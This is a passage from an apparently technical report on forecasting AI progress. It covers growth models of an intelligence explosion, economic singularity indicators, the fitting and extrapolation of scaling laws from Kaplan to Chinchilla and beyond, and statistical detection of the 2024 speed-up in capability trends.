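Whether software alone can cause an explosion depends heavily on whether experiments must grow along with the largest training runs. If they must, the limited data suggest it can't, but nobody outside the leading companies has enough data to tell. Chan and colleagues want those companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI researchers. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) also proposes surveys and field experiments inside the companies. A direct refutation would be a growth rate that stayed flat or fell while fully automated research kept improving the software. Until research is fully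 automated, *R* doesn't grow in proportion to *A*, so a steady trend today doesn't rule out a later explosion.

For the economy as a whole, *r* appears to be much lower. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (2023) cites an estimate of about 0.32 for the United States. A value that low would rule out an explosion driven by research alone, but not one in which machines also replace workers. In that case output follows *Y* = *AK*, and growth still rises with *A*, even if *A* improves slowly.

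### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

In *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021), the economist William Nordhaus looked for signs of such an explosion in ordinary economic statistics, using tests he had first circulated in 2015. He defined the singularity as economic growth above 20% a year. In his model, the elasticity of substitution is above 1 and information technology improves rapidly, so capital gradually takes over production.

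The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* (2026) updates three of the six tests every month and adds other indicators. The table compares the 2015 results with the lab's 1 July 2026 assessment.

| Indicator | What it should do before an explosion | Nordhaus, 2015 | Stanford, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elasticity of substitution between capital and labour | Exceed 1 | Ambiguous | Not included |
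| Productivity growth | Rise | Failed | Neutral |
| Capital's share of income | Rise towards 100% | Passed | Strong evidence |
| Capital per unit of output | Rise faster and faster | Failed | Not included |
| Information technology's share of capital | Rise towards 100% | Passed | Strong on one measure, mild on two |
| Productivity growth outside the technology industry | Rise, if official statistics miss gains in technology | Failed | Not included |

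Nordhaus used the two positive results to estimate when an economic singularity would arrive. In his simulation, growth passes 20% when capital's share of income reaches 80%. That share had been rising by about 0.47 percentage points a year, a pace at which it would reach 80% around 2100, give or take 20 years. The trend in information technology's share of capital put the date more than a century away. He concluded that "the economic singularity is not near". But both estimates extend past trends at their old pace, so they exclude the acceleration that the tests are supposed to detect.

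Nordhaus also warned that the rise in capital's share might have nothing to do with information technology. Some economists think that much of it reflects housing or measurement error.

Capital per unit of output may fall during a growth explosion, rather than rise as the test assumes. If output follows *Y* = *AK*, the ratio is 1/*A*, which falls as technology improves. The Stanford lab dropped the test because the ratio could rise at first but would probably fall in the end. The slow fall that Nordhaus found is therefore weak evidence against an explosion. The lab left out the other two tests because it lacked timely, regularly updated estimates.

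### The data for 2025 and 2026

Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026) tracks 12 indicators for evidence of an AI-driven transformation. In July 2026, two showed strong evidence, four showed mild evidence and six were neutral. In May, two had shown strong evidence, three had shown mild evidence and seven had been neutral. The lab saw no decisive evidence in either month.

To classify an indicator, the lab fits a trend to data that usually run from 1997 to 2019. It then simulates what would have happened if the indicator had stayed around its 2010 level, with normal fluctuations. A value above 80% of the simulations counts as mild evidence, and one above 95% as strong evidence. If nothing had changed, about two of the 12 indicators would still pass the 80% threshold by chance. Six did, which would happen only about 2% of the time if the indicators were independent,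 but several measure overlapping kinds of investment.

The choice of a flat line from 2010 matters more, because an indicator that was already rising before 2010 will eventually count as strong evidence if its trend continues. Both indicators in that category, capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business assets, are continuing their old upward trends, so a test for a structural break might not detect one in either.

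Output looks ordinary. US labour productivity rose 2.1% over the year to the third quarter of 2026 (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*). *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI's effect on productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes that predate generative AI.

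Investment, however, has changed a great deal. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest US technology firms spent $380 billion on capital in 2025, with about twice as much forecast for 2026. It argues that these firms risk bankruptcy unless their profits grow to match. To justify the spending, a boom would have to make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. In the resulting model, the economy is expected to grow by about 7% a year in the long term, though with large risks. The calculation shows what the firms must believe if they are investing rationally, but those beliefs could be wrong.

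### Can output statistics give a warning in time?

Official statistics arrive late. The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release* for 2025 on 20 November 2026, almost 11 months after the year ended. If full automation had begun at the end of 2025, Chan and colleagues' central values imply that AI software would have been improving more than twice as fast by the publication date as when automation began.

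First estimates of productivity growth can also change substantially. Newsroom America reported on 6 August 2026 that productivity had grown at an annual rate of 1.4% in the second quarter. By 5 November, that figure had been revised to 2.1% and the first estimate for the third quarter was 3.6%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). The revision cut the increase between the two quarters by about a third, from 2.2 to 1.5 percentage points.

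Detecting a change in average growth would take time even with perfect data. Suppose quarterly growth has a standard deviation of 2.5 percentage points and its average rises from 2% to 4%. A test with a 5% false alarm rate would need about ten quarters to have an 80% chance of detecting the change.

Early gains may not show up in the statistics. Ma (2026) describes the "J-curve" argument that a technology like AI first requires huge investment, which hides its benefits, and only later raises productivity. An explosion could also begin inside a few AI companies, long before other businesses change how they work.

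Still, the growth models ultimately forecast output. The Stanford lab prefers direct economic measures to more speculative leading indicators because any transformation should eventually affect them. Large changes would also be obvious, since with the same scatter, growth of 20% a year would be about seven standard deviations above normal in a single quarter. Output statistics can therefore confirm a growth explosion quickly once it reaches the wider economy, but they are poor at detecting its beginning.

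Interest rates might react sooner, because people who expect to be much richer have less reason to save. The lab's indicator for real interest rates was neutral in the June edition of *Tracking the economic singularity* and showed mild evidence in July. But in Wachter and Wachter's model, the prospect of 7% growth raises the risk-free rate by only about half a percentage point, because investors also want safe assets when the future is so uncertain. Ordinary economic changes can easily move rates by that much.

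### Erdil's case for a long wait

Forecasters with the same data still disagree about when AI will automate the economy. In April 2025 Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, the founders of a company that aims to automate all work, told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that human-level AI was still three decades away. Erdil mainly pointed to bottlenecks. He said AI was improving quickly at specialised skills, but the basic abilities an independent agent needs seemed much harder to build, and even reasoning models lacked some that animals have.

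By November 2026, Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Patel (2026) hosted a debate between Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*. Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50% and expected superintelligence in 2027. Both thought society needed a plan in either case.

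Patel (2026) had already replied to the long-wait view two weeks earlier in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, which argues that AI's rapid progress on work with checkable answers will extend to AI research, which AI is already speeding up. AI could then match the best human researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. If that is right, only a bottleneck within AI research, such as experiments that need ever more computing power, could prevent an explosion, even if progress in robotics or office work is slow.

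The forecasts for 2027 will only partly test this disagreement. Erdil expects AI that can beat any game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed, but success at both would fit Kokotajlo's view just as well. The result for 2029 will be more informative, though not decisive. An explosion before then is at least 2.5 times as likely on Kokotajlo's forecast as on Erdil's, and the lack of one is at least 1.6 times as likely on Erdil's as on Kokotajlo's.

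## Scaling laws and the limits of their extrapolation, 2020 to 2026

Scaling laws are easier to test than growth models because a researcher can fit a law to small AI models and then train a larger model to check it. But the most influential scaling law of 2020 misled developers for two years. It fitted its data closely but did not account for ways in which small models differ from large ones.

### The formula

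A language model learns to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its loss is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. A lower loss means better predictions. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, proposed the formula that researchers now use most:

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

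Here *L* is the loss, *N* is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and *D* is the number of training tokens. *E* is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data, because nobody can predict text perfectly. The second term is the extra loss from a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from finite data. *A* and *B* set the size of these terms, while *α* and *β* set how fast they shrink as *N* and *D* grow. Researchers estimate all five constants from training runs.

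Training takes about 6*ND* arithmetic operations, so a developer with a fixed budget *C* must choose between a larger model and more data. Minimising the loss for a given budget gives

$$N_{\text{best}}\propto C^{a},\qquad a=\frac{\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

If *α* and *β* are equal, *a* is 0.5, and the model and its data should grow at the same rate.

### How Chinchilla replaced the 2020 law

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) estimated *a* at 0.73 from models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, and concluded that developers should spend most of any extra computing power on larger models. OpenAI's GPT-3 had 175 billion parameters and DeepMind's Gopher had 280 billion, but each was trained on only about 300 billion tokens, fewer than two per parameter.

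Hoffmann and colleagues trained more than 400 models, with up to 16 billion parameters, and found that the optimal model size grows with the computing budget raised to the power of about 0.5. If the budget grows a thousandfold, the optimal model becomes 32 times larger with an exponent of 0.5 and 155 times larger with an exponent of 0.73. To test their estimate, they trained Chinchilla, which used about as much computing power as Gopher but had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks.

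Kaplan and colleagues tried to estimate where their laws would fail. Above a certain amount of computing power, their formula for computing power predicted a lower loss than their formula for data allowed, so at least one had to be wrong. They put this point at roughly 10,000 petaflop/s-days, or about 10²⁴ operations, and warned that it could be ten times lower or higher. But the 2020 law led to a poor choice of model size at a much smaller scale. At 10²¹ operations, Hoffmann and colleagues compared a model of the size it recommended with one of the size they recommended, and theirs was clearly better. A contradiction between two formulas therefore gives only an upper bound on the scale at which a law starts to fail.

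Hoffmann and colleagues' main explanation was mostly wrong. They blamed the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers usually lower it over a run, but Kaplan and colleagues had used the same long schedule for every run, so short runs ended before the rate had fallen. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced the 2020 result and then corrected its suspected causes one by one.

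| Setup | Estimate of *a* |
|---|---|
| Reproduction of the 2020 method | 0.84 |
| Count the computation in the last layer | 0.71 |
| Shorten the warm-up at the start of training | 0.60 |
| Lower the learning rate to suit each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tune batch size and learning rate for each model size | 0.50 |

The final setup kept the learning rate constant after the warm-up, the period in which it gradually rises, so lowering it afterward can't be essential. The important errors all affected small models most. Leaving out the last layer understated the computation by about 10% for the larger models but about 90% for the smallest. The warm-up used more tokens than some small models needed for all their training. With the original batch size (the amount of text processed per step), the best small models trained for only a few hundred steps.

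Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, reached a similar result by calculation. They used the Chinchilla formula to simulate models of the sizes Kaplan and colleagues had used, without counting the embedding parameters, which convert tokens into numbers. This raised the estimate of *a* from about 0.5 to between 0.74 and 0.78. Pearce and Song attribute more of the discrepancy to counting than Porian and colleagues do, but both groups found that the learning-rate schedule mattered little.

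The 2020 law described small models, trained and measured in a particular way, and it failed when developers applied it to large ones. This problem could not be detected from how closely the law fitted the data. In Porian and colleagues' reproduction, a power law explained 99.9% of the variation under the flawed setup (*R*² = 0.999) and 99.7% under the corrected one (*R*² = 0.997).

### The 2024 refit

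The Chinchilla formula also had errors. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered data on 240 training runs from the positions and colours of points in a published chart, and refitted the formula's five constants.

| Fit | *E* | *A* | *B* | *α* | *β* | Best tokens per parameter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | About 70 |
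| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | About 20 |

Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over all runs instead of adding them up, so their fitting software stopped before it found the best values and their uncertainty looked far too small. Their interval for *a* was 0.454 to 0.455, and Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that an interval this narrow would have required about 600,000 training runs. The original constants also did not match the 20 tokens per parameter used to train Chinchilla. Hoffmann and colleagues' estimates of *a* from two other methods agreed with the refit, so their practical advice still held.

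With the refitted constants, the predicted loss fell from 2.00 for Gopher to 1.97 for Chinchilla. Limited data added 0.13 to Gopher's predicted loss and limited model size added 0.05. For Chinchilla, each added about 0.08.

Even the refitted constants are uncertain. The standard error of *B* is 1,293, more than half its value. Very different combinations of constants can fit the same runs almost equally well, so researchers start the fitting software from thousands of different points. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes this procedure.

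### Scaling laws with a bend

A power law is a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, once the analyst has subtracted the floor *E*. Many measures of performance bend instead. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula that joins several straight segments:

$$y=a+\frac{b}{x^{c_0}}\;g_1(x)\,g_2(x)\cdots g_n(x),\qquad g_i(x)=\frac{1}{\left[1+(x/d_i)^{1/f_i}\right]^{c_i f_i}}$$

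Here *y* is the measure of performance, such as an error rate, and *x* is the quantity that grows, such as computing power. The constant *a* is the limit that *y* approaches, *b* sets the height of the first segment, and *c*₀ is its slope. The curve has *n* bends, one for each factor *gᵢ*. Bend *i* happens at scale *dᵢ* and changes the slope by *cᵢ*, and a smaller *fᵢ* makes it sharper. Without bends, the formula is an ordinary power law that levels off at *a*.

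In a comparison of five formulas, this one gave the best extrapolations on 69% of image tasks and 75% of language tasks. The next best formula did so on 14% and 10%. But these tests covered bends that had already begun to show in the data.

The formula shows why that matters. The table gives how far the error falls below the old line after a bend that steepens the slope by 1, ignoring the floor.

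| Scale of the model | Gradual bend (*f* = 1) | Sharp bend (*f* = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth of the scale of the bend | 9% | 0% |
| Half | 33% | 0.01% |
| At the bend | 50% | 7% |
| Twice | 67% | 50% |

A forecaster could detect the gradual bend from models far smaller than *d*, but the sharp one is invisible at half that scale.

Caballero and colleagues found the same limit in an experiment on adding four-digit numbers. Performance began to improve much faster at about 415 training examples, but the formula predicted the rest of the curve only when it was fitted to results that extended to at least 720 examples. In a noiseless simulation, it still needed results up to 415 examples. A forecaster can therefore use the formula to project a bend that has begun, but not to rule out a sharp one at a larger scale.

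### Do abilities appear suddenly?

In 2022 researchers began arguing about sharp bends in scaling curves as part of a dispute over "emergent abilities". In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller ones lack, and concluded that extrapolating from smaller models is not enough to predict them.

Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo argued in 2023 that the choice of metric creates many of the sudden jumps in model performance. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) summarises their argument. If a test gives credit only for a perfect answer, steady improvement can look like a sudden leap. For example, if an answer has ten tokens and the model has the same independent chance of getting each one right, its chance of a perfect answer is that chance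 raised to the tenth power.

| Chance of getting each token right | Chance of a perfect answer |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 80% | 11% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 95% | 60% |

When Schaeffer and colleagues switched to continuous metrics, they found mostly smooth curves, though they accepted that some real jumps might exist.

The best evidence against a purely metric-based explanation comes from Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*. They trained more than 30 models on the same data and tested them on 12 sets of tasks. On eight, scores improved steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all exam questions or mathematical word problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2. For the exam questions, the probability that the model gave to the correct option showed the same threshold, even though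 it is a continuous metric. A third metric, the Brier score, did improve before the threshold, but Du and colleagues argue that this doesn't always mean the model is better at the task.

Changing the metric does not remove every jump. *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) describes a retrieval task that a model can't solve without a minimum number of layers. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models that differed only in their random starting values fell into two groups on an addition task, one much better than the other, even under a continuous metric. A developer who trains one model at each size could therefore see a jump by chance, because the larger model landed in the better group.

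Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is still useful to forecasters, because a continuous metric can show progress while the pass rate is near zero. But forecasters also need to know how that metric translates into success at the task. This relationship is simple in the ten-token example, but nobody knows it for a long software project.

Another approach is to make the task easier. In *Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026), small models receive part of the solution as a hint, which lifts their scores above zero. A formula based on computing power and the amount of help then predicts how the largest models will do without hints. The tests include only tasks on which some models in a family score zero without hints and others don't, which are the cases where ordinary extrapolation has the least information to use.

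### Predicting task performance from loss

Developers usually forecast task scores by predicting the loss from computing power and then converting the loss into a score with a second fitted curve. The second step is much less reliable. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18, or 39%. On the other 28, scores got worse with scale, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were too noisy to predict.

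Loss can fail to predict task performance partly because it covers all kinds of text, while a task needs particular skills. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two collections of web text, C4 and RedPajama. On a question-answering task, RedPajama looked better when they measured the loss on C4, but C4 looked better when they measured it on computer code, even though the task scores were the same in both comparisons. A multiple-choice score also depends on how much probability the model gives to the wrong options, which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure.

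Seemingly minor details can also change the trend. Of the ten tasks that two research groups had both studied, Lourie and colleagues describe three on which the groups' results differed markedly. On a test of common sense, scores rose and fell in one group's results but followed a clean scaling law in the other's. The groups had used different model designs and different numbers of answer choices.

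Other researchers have had more success under narrower conditions. *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training* (2025) predicts accuracy directly from computing power, without first predicting loss. For models trained with up to 6.7 times the computing power of any in the fit, the average error was below three percentage points. However, the fit left out runs that scored within five points of chance, so the method works only once models score clearly above chance.

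*Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) measures how far scaling-law forecasts can extrapolate. When models had up to 100 attempts at each problem, forecasts were useful if the largest model in the fit had at least a hundredth of the target model's compute. With 10,000 attempts, it needed about a thirtieth. These limits come from one benchmark and one set of models, so they may not apply elsewhere.

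### Reinforcement learning and answer-time computing

After a model has learned to predict text, developers improve it further with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts tasks and training strengthens the behaviour that scores well. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) models the pass rate *R* with an S-shaped curve:

$$R(C)=R_0+\frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

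*A* and *B* have new meanings here. *R*₀ is the starting pass rate, *A* is the ceiling, *C*_mid is the computing power needed for half of the possible gain, and *B* sets how steeply the curve rises.

A forecaster can't accurately estimate the ceiling before growth starts to slow. Suppose two training methods both start at a 20% pass rate and have *B* = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a *C*_mid of 10 units, and the other has a ceiling of 80% and a *C*_mid of 15.5. After four units of computing power, their pass rates are 31% and 32%, but after 100 units they are 56% and 72%.

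*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that most training runs stop long before the ceiling appears. It compares the S-curve with a simpler law in which each doubling of computing power adds the same number of points. Both fitted the data with an average *R*² above 0.99. Their extrapolations were reliable up to twice the computing power in mathematics, but varied more in coding and planning. By comparison, some forecasts for ordinary training can cover a factor of 100.

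*An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues that scaling laws don't exist for arbitrary reinforcement-learning environments. In these environments, learning changes a model's behaviour, which changes the data it learns from next, whereas a model trained on fixed text doesn't affect its data.

Models can also use more computing power when they answer, which helped change the trend in capabilities from 2024. *Parcae* (2026) studies models that pass text through the same layers several times. The loss after *T* passes follows

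$$L(T)=L_\infty+Z\,e^{-zT}$$

where *L*∞ is the lowest loss that more passes can achieve, and *Z* and *z* are fitted constants. Each extra pass removes the same share of the remaining gap, so the benefit fades quickly. It levelled off near the number of passes used in training, which means that a forecaster can't keep extending the early gains.

*Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) defines a plateau by having an agent attempt the same tasks with increasing token budgets. The plateau is the last budget at which the increase still brought a statistically significant gain. For Qwen3-235B on search tasks, the plateau was 112,000 tokens. With few tasks, this test can miss small gains and place the plateau too low.

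The computing a model uses to answer questions also affects which models developers should train. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the rule of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising loss on a fixed training budget. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) also counts the computing used to generate several answers, which favours smaller models trained on more data. If a developer abandons the 20-token rule, the loss formula may still be correct, but a forecaster who uses the rule to estimate a model's size from its training computing will get the size wrong.

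### How to check a scaling fit

The most direct way to check a scaling law is to fit it without the largest runs and then predict their loss. *Predict before you train* (2026) did this for models of particle-physics data, fitting runs of up to 3 × 10¹⁸ operations and predicting the loss of five models that used up to 113 times as many. The largest error was 0.66%. The test should extrapolate about as far as the forecast does, because a successful prediction at twice the scale is little evidence about a hundred times the scale.

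A high *R*² can't replace this check. On one data set in *Skaling* (2026), the Chinchilla formula had an *R*² of 0.992 and an average error of 0.8% within the range of the fit, but its average error was 5.2% far outside that range.

Forecasters should also expect the error to grow with distance. If the estimated exponent is wrong by *δ*, the predicted loss above the floor will be wrong by a factor of about

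$$\left(\frac{C_{\text{new}}}{C_{\text{fit}}}\right)^{\delta}$$

where *C*_fit is the computing power of the largest runs in the fit. With *δ* = 0.02, the error is about 10% at 100 times the computing power and 20% at 10,000 times. A held-out run that misses by much more than this, and by more than repeated runs differ from each other, is evidence that the law has changed.

Residuals can show that a formula is wrong before a larger run is available. Suppose the true losses follow the refitted Chinchilla formula with the best model size for each budget, but the forecaster fits a power law without a floor, as Kaplan and colleagues did. For five budgets from 10¹⁸ to 10²² operations, the true losses differ from the fitted line by +3.6%, −1.9%, −3.4%, −1.5% and +3.3%. The *R*² is 0.97, but the residuals form a U, whereas random noise would leave no pattern. Extended to 10²⁴ operations, the line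 predicts a loss of 1.62, but the true value is 1.96.

A forecaster can also refit the law as results from larger runs become available and check whether its constants change. The next table uses the same true losses but fits each line to only two neighbouring budgets.

| Budgets in the fit | Fitted exponent | Predicted loss at 10²⁴ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ and 10¹⁹ | 0.076 | 1.21 |
| 10¹⁹ and 10²⁰ | 0.059 | 1.48 |
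| 10²⁰ and 10²¹ | 0.044 | 1.70 |
| 10²¹ and 10²² | 0.032 | 1.85 |

The exponent falls every time and the forecast is always too low, whereas noise would move the exponent both up and down. The first three forecasts are below the floor of 1.82.

Fits to real training runs also drift. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) fits 217 of the Chinchilla runs, all below 10²¹ operations, and gets an *a* of 0.56 to 0.57, depending on how it measures the error. Besiroglu and colleagues got 0.51 from a set that included larger runs. Their fitting method was slightly different, so the choice of runs may not explain the whole difference.

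The last check, which needs no new measurements, is to compare the new model's data mixture and training recipe with those of the models used for the fit, including the learning-rate schedule, the batch size and how parameters are counted. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) reports evidence that models with the same loss have similar abilities even if their size or design differs, as long as their training data are the same. So if a developer adds much more code to the data, a forecaster should refit the curve that converts loss into task scores, even if the loss is exactly as predicted.

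This comparison should also include the ratio of tokens to parameters. If every run in a fit has 20 tokens per parameter, model size and data always grow together, so the fit can't separate their effects. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) tested such fits on models with other ratios. The average *R*² was only 0.78 for the Chinchilla formula and 0.50 for Kaplan and colleagues' formula.

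When the training recipe changes, a developer can train a few small models with the new recipe and refit the scaling law. Outside forecasters can rarely do this, because leading developers seldom publish their full recipes. Forecasters should therefore widen their prediction intervals when a developer announces a new training method, as they would after news of a change in spending.

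## The change in capability trends in 2024

AI capabilities began to improve faster in 2024, but forecasters didn't have strong evidence of this until 2026. Several groups have looked for the change in the same few data sets, so it is a good test of how the methods in the earlier sections perform on real AI data.

### First signs in 2025

In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that the time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 104 days among models from 2024 onwards. If the faster trend continued, AI would probably handle month-long software tasks in 2027 or early 2028 instead of late 2029.

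However, the faster trend rested on only six models, and Kwa and colleagues could not rule out that it was noise. The trend remained when they gave partial credit for unfinished tasks. A separate set of programming tasks gave an even shorter doubling time of about 70 days, but that figure was probably too low. The time estimates for the easiest tasks were too short, which made early models look weaker than they were and the trend look steeper. Kwa and colleagues recommended a proper test for a change of slope if the faster growth continued.

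They also suggested that growth had sped up because developers had started to use reinforcement learning to train models to carry out long sequences of actions. This training could raise the growth rate for years, or it could give a one-time boost from the easiest improvements, after which the doubling time would return to seven months.

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, forecasters still could not tell whether AI progress had moved to a faster trend or jumped once. Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, explains why progress had been slower than some arguments had suggested. Greatly expanded reinforcement learning might have produced an eight-hour time horizon by then, but GPT-5 reached only 2 hours and 17 minutes. Greenblatt estimated that time horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025,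 compared with 185 days in 2024 and 210 days historically, so progress in 2025 was roughly 50% faster than the long-run rate. But the data also fitted a single jump in April 2025, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o3, followed by growth close to the old rate. Greenblatt concluded that human-level general AI before 2029 had become substantially less likely.

METR's time horizons, as Epoch AI lists them, show how easily any conclusion at that point could change. The table gives the doubling time from o3, which had a horizon of 91 minutes, to three later models.

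| Later model | Release date | Time horizon | Doubling time since o3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 137 minutes | 192 days |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 19 November 2025 | 162 minutes | 263 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 289 minutes | 134 days |

The one-time jump looked like the better explanation on 19 November, but Claude Opus 4.5 made it look wrong five days later. The confidence interval for Opus 4.5 ran from 1.8 to 20 hours, so the result for this one model wasn't enough to settle the question either.

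### Dating the break

Epoch AI also looked for the break in the ECI. It took 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025 and kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then fitted two connected straight lines, tried 5,000 possible dates for the meeting point, and chose the date that gave the smallest squared residuals.

| | Best estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Growth before the break | 8.3 points a year | 6 to 11 |
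| Growth after the break | 15.5 points a year | 13 to 18 |
| Speed-up | 1.85 times | 1.3 to 3.1 |
| Date of the break | 8 April 2024 | March 2023 to August 2024 |

Epoch AI rounds this to a 90% acceleration. The same method found a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizons, but dated it to October 2024.

Epoch AI compared the bent line for the ECI with a straight one using the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a score that penalises extra parameters. By this measure, the evidence favoured a break by about six to one. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, the bent line still scored better in about 80% of the samples.

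This comparison somewhat overstates the evidence for the break, because BIC counts the break date as one ordinary parameter even though Epoch AI picked the best of 5,000 dates. Andrews's critical values, from the section on statistical tests, account for such a search. Epoch AI's published scores imply that adding the break reduced the squared residuals by about 42%, which gives a test statistic of about 10. The 5% critical value for a search this wide is between 8.7 and 9.7, so the break narrowly passes. However, Andrews's values assume a much larger sample than 17 models.

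An estimated break in April 2024 is compatible with a change that happened in September, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. Their release on 12 September fell after the end of the 90% interval, but the method forces the two lines to meet, so it cannot represent a jump. If reasoning models started above the old trend and then improved faster, their line would cross the old one at a date before any of them existed. Epoch AI later fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and these cross in February 2024.

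### How soon could a test have found it?

Ho and colleagues simulated an acceleration in AI progress to test how quickly a forecaster could detect it. In a typical simulation, they created 600 artificial models over ten years, with the rate of progress suddenly doubling, and 30 benchmarks that became steadily harder. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and discarded scores near 0% or 100%. Using only the remaining scores, they estimated each model's capability, fit two lines to the best models, and compared the slopes. They counted an acceleration as detected if the later slope was steeper than the earlier one by more than a set factor.

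As the first section described, the method usually detected a speed-up within two to three months but gave many false alarms, at a rate of 14% to 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. Noise also had the largest effect on detection time, and raising it eightfold made detection take about four times as long. Detection was 27% faster when all models sped up than when only a quarter did. The method detected a fourfold speed-up only slightly sooner than a twofold one.

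Detection in two to three months is much faster than in the earlier examples where a forecaster needed a year or more, mainly because the simulated data had so little scatter. In the example settings that Ho and colleagues give, models scatter around the trend by 0.05 units while the trend rises by 0.55 units a year, so the scatter equals about one month of progress. In the time horizon examples, the scatter was one doubling, or seven months of progress at the old rate.

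Ho and colleagues then ran the method on real data. It placed a break in April 2024, with growth of 0.352 units a year before and 0.689 after. The ratio of these rates, 1.95, was just below their threshold of 2, so it did not count as a detected acceleration. When they added the sparse data from before 2023, the ratio fell to about 1.7 and the break moved to mid-2024.

A ratio of 1.95 is not good evidence that nothing changed. The threshold is the same however precisely the data determine the ratio, whether they cover ten models or hundreds. Ho and colleagues call their method ad hoc and suggest that forecasters use established time-series tests instead.

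A line fitted at the start of September 2024, without knowledge of the break, slightly underestimated the best models of the following year. All the models that set records after October 2024 were reasoning models, so a forecaster using that line would have seen a series of modest errors in the same direction, all from one new type of model.

### Epoch AI's contest between eight curves

Progress can also speed up gradually. Epoch AI's first analysis compared a bent line only with a straight one, so it could not distinguish a sudden change from gradual acceleration. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight curves, listed here from slowest implied growth to fastest.

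| Curve | Formula | Implied progress |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | *a* + *bt* | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | A jump and a new constant rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two if BIC prefers a break | At most one change of rate |
| Log-augmented line | *a* + *t*(*b* + *c* ln *t*) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | *a* + *bt* + *ct*² | Rate rises by the same amount each year |
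| Power law | *a* + *b*(*t* + *t*₀)*ᵖ*, with *p* above 1 | Acceleration that depends on *p* |
| Exponential | *a* + *be*^(*ct*) | Rate rises by the same percentage each year |
| Hyperbolic | *a* + *b*/(*t*₀ − *t*) | Infinite at date *t*₀ |

Epoch AI fitted these curves to four measures of capability: the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon, a measure it built from several mathematics tests, and another it built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems.

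Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models, not by how closely they fitted past data. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to models released before June 2024 and predicted the scores of later ones. It then added one more model to the fit, predicted again, and repeated this through the rest of the record. The main measure was the typical error for models up to six months ahead. Epoch AI chose the six-month limit in advance, so it could not pick the limit that best suited a curve it favoured.

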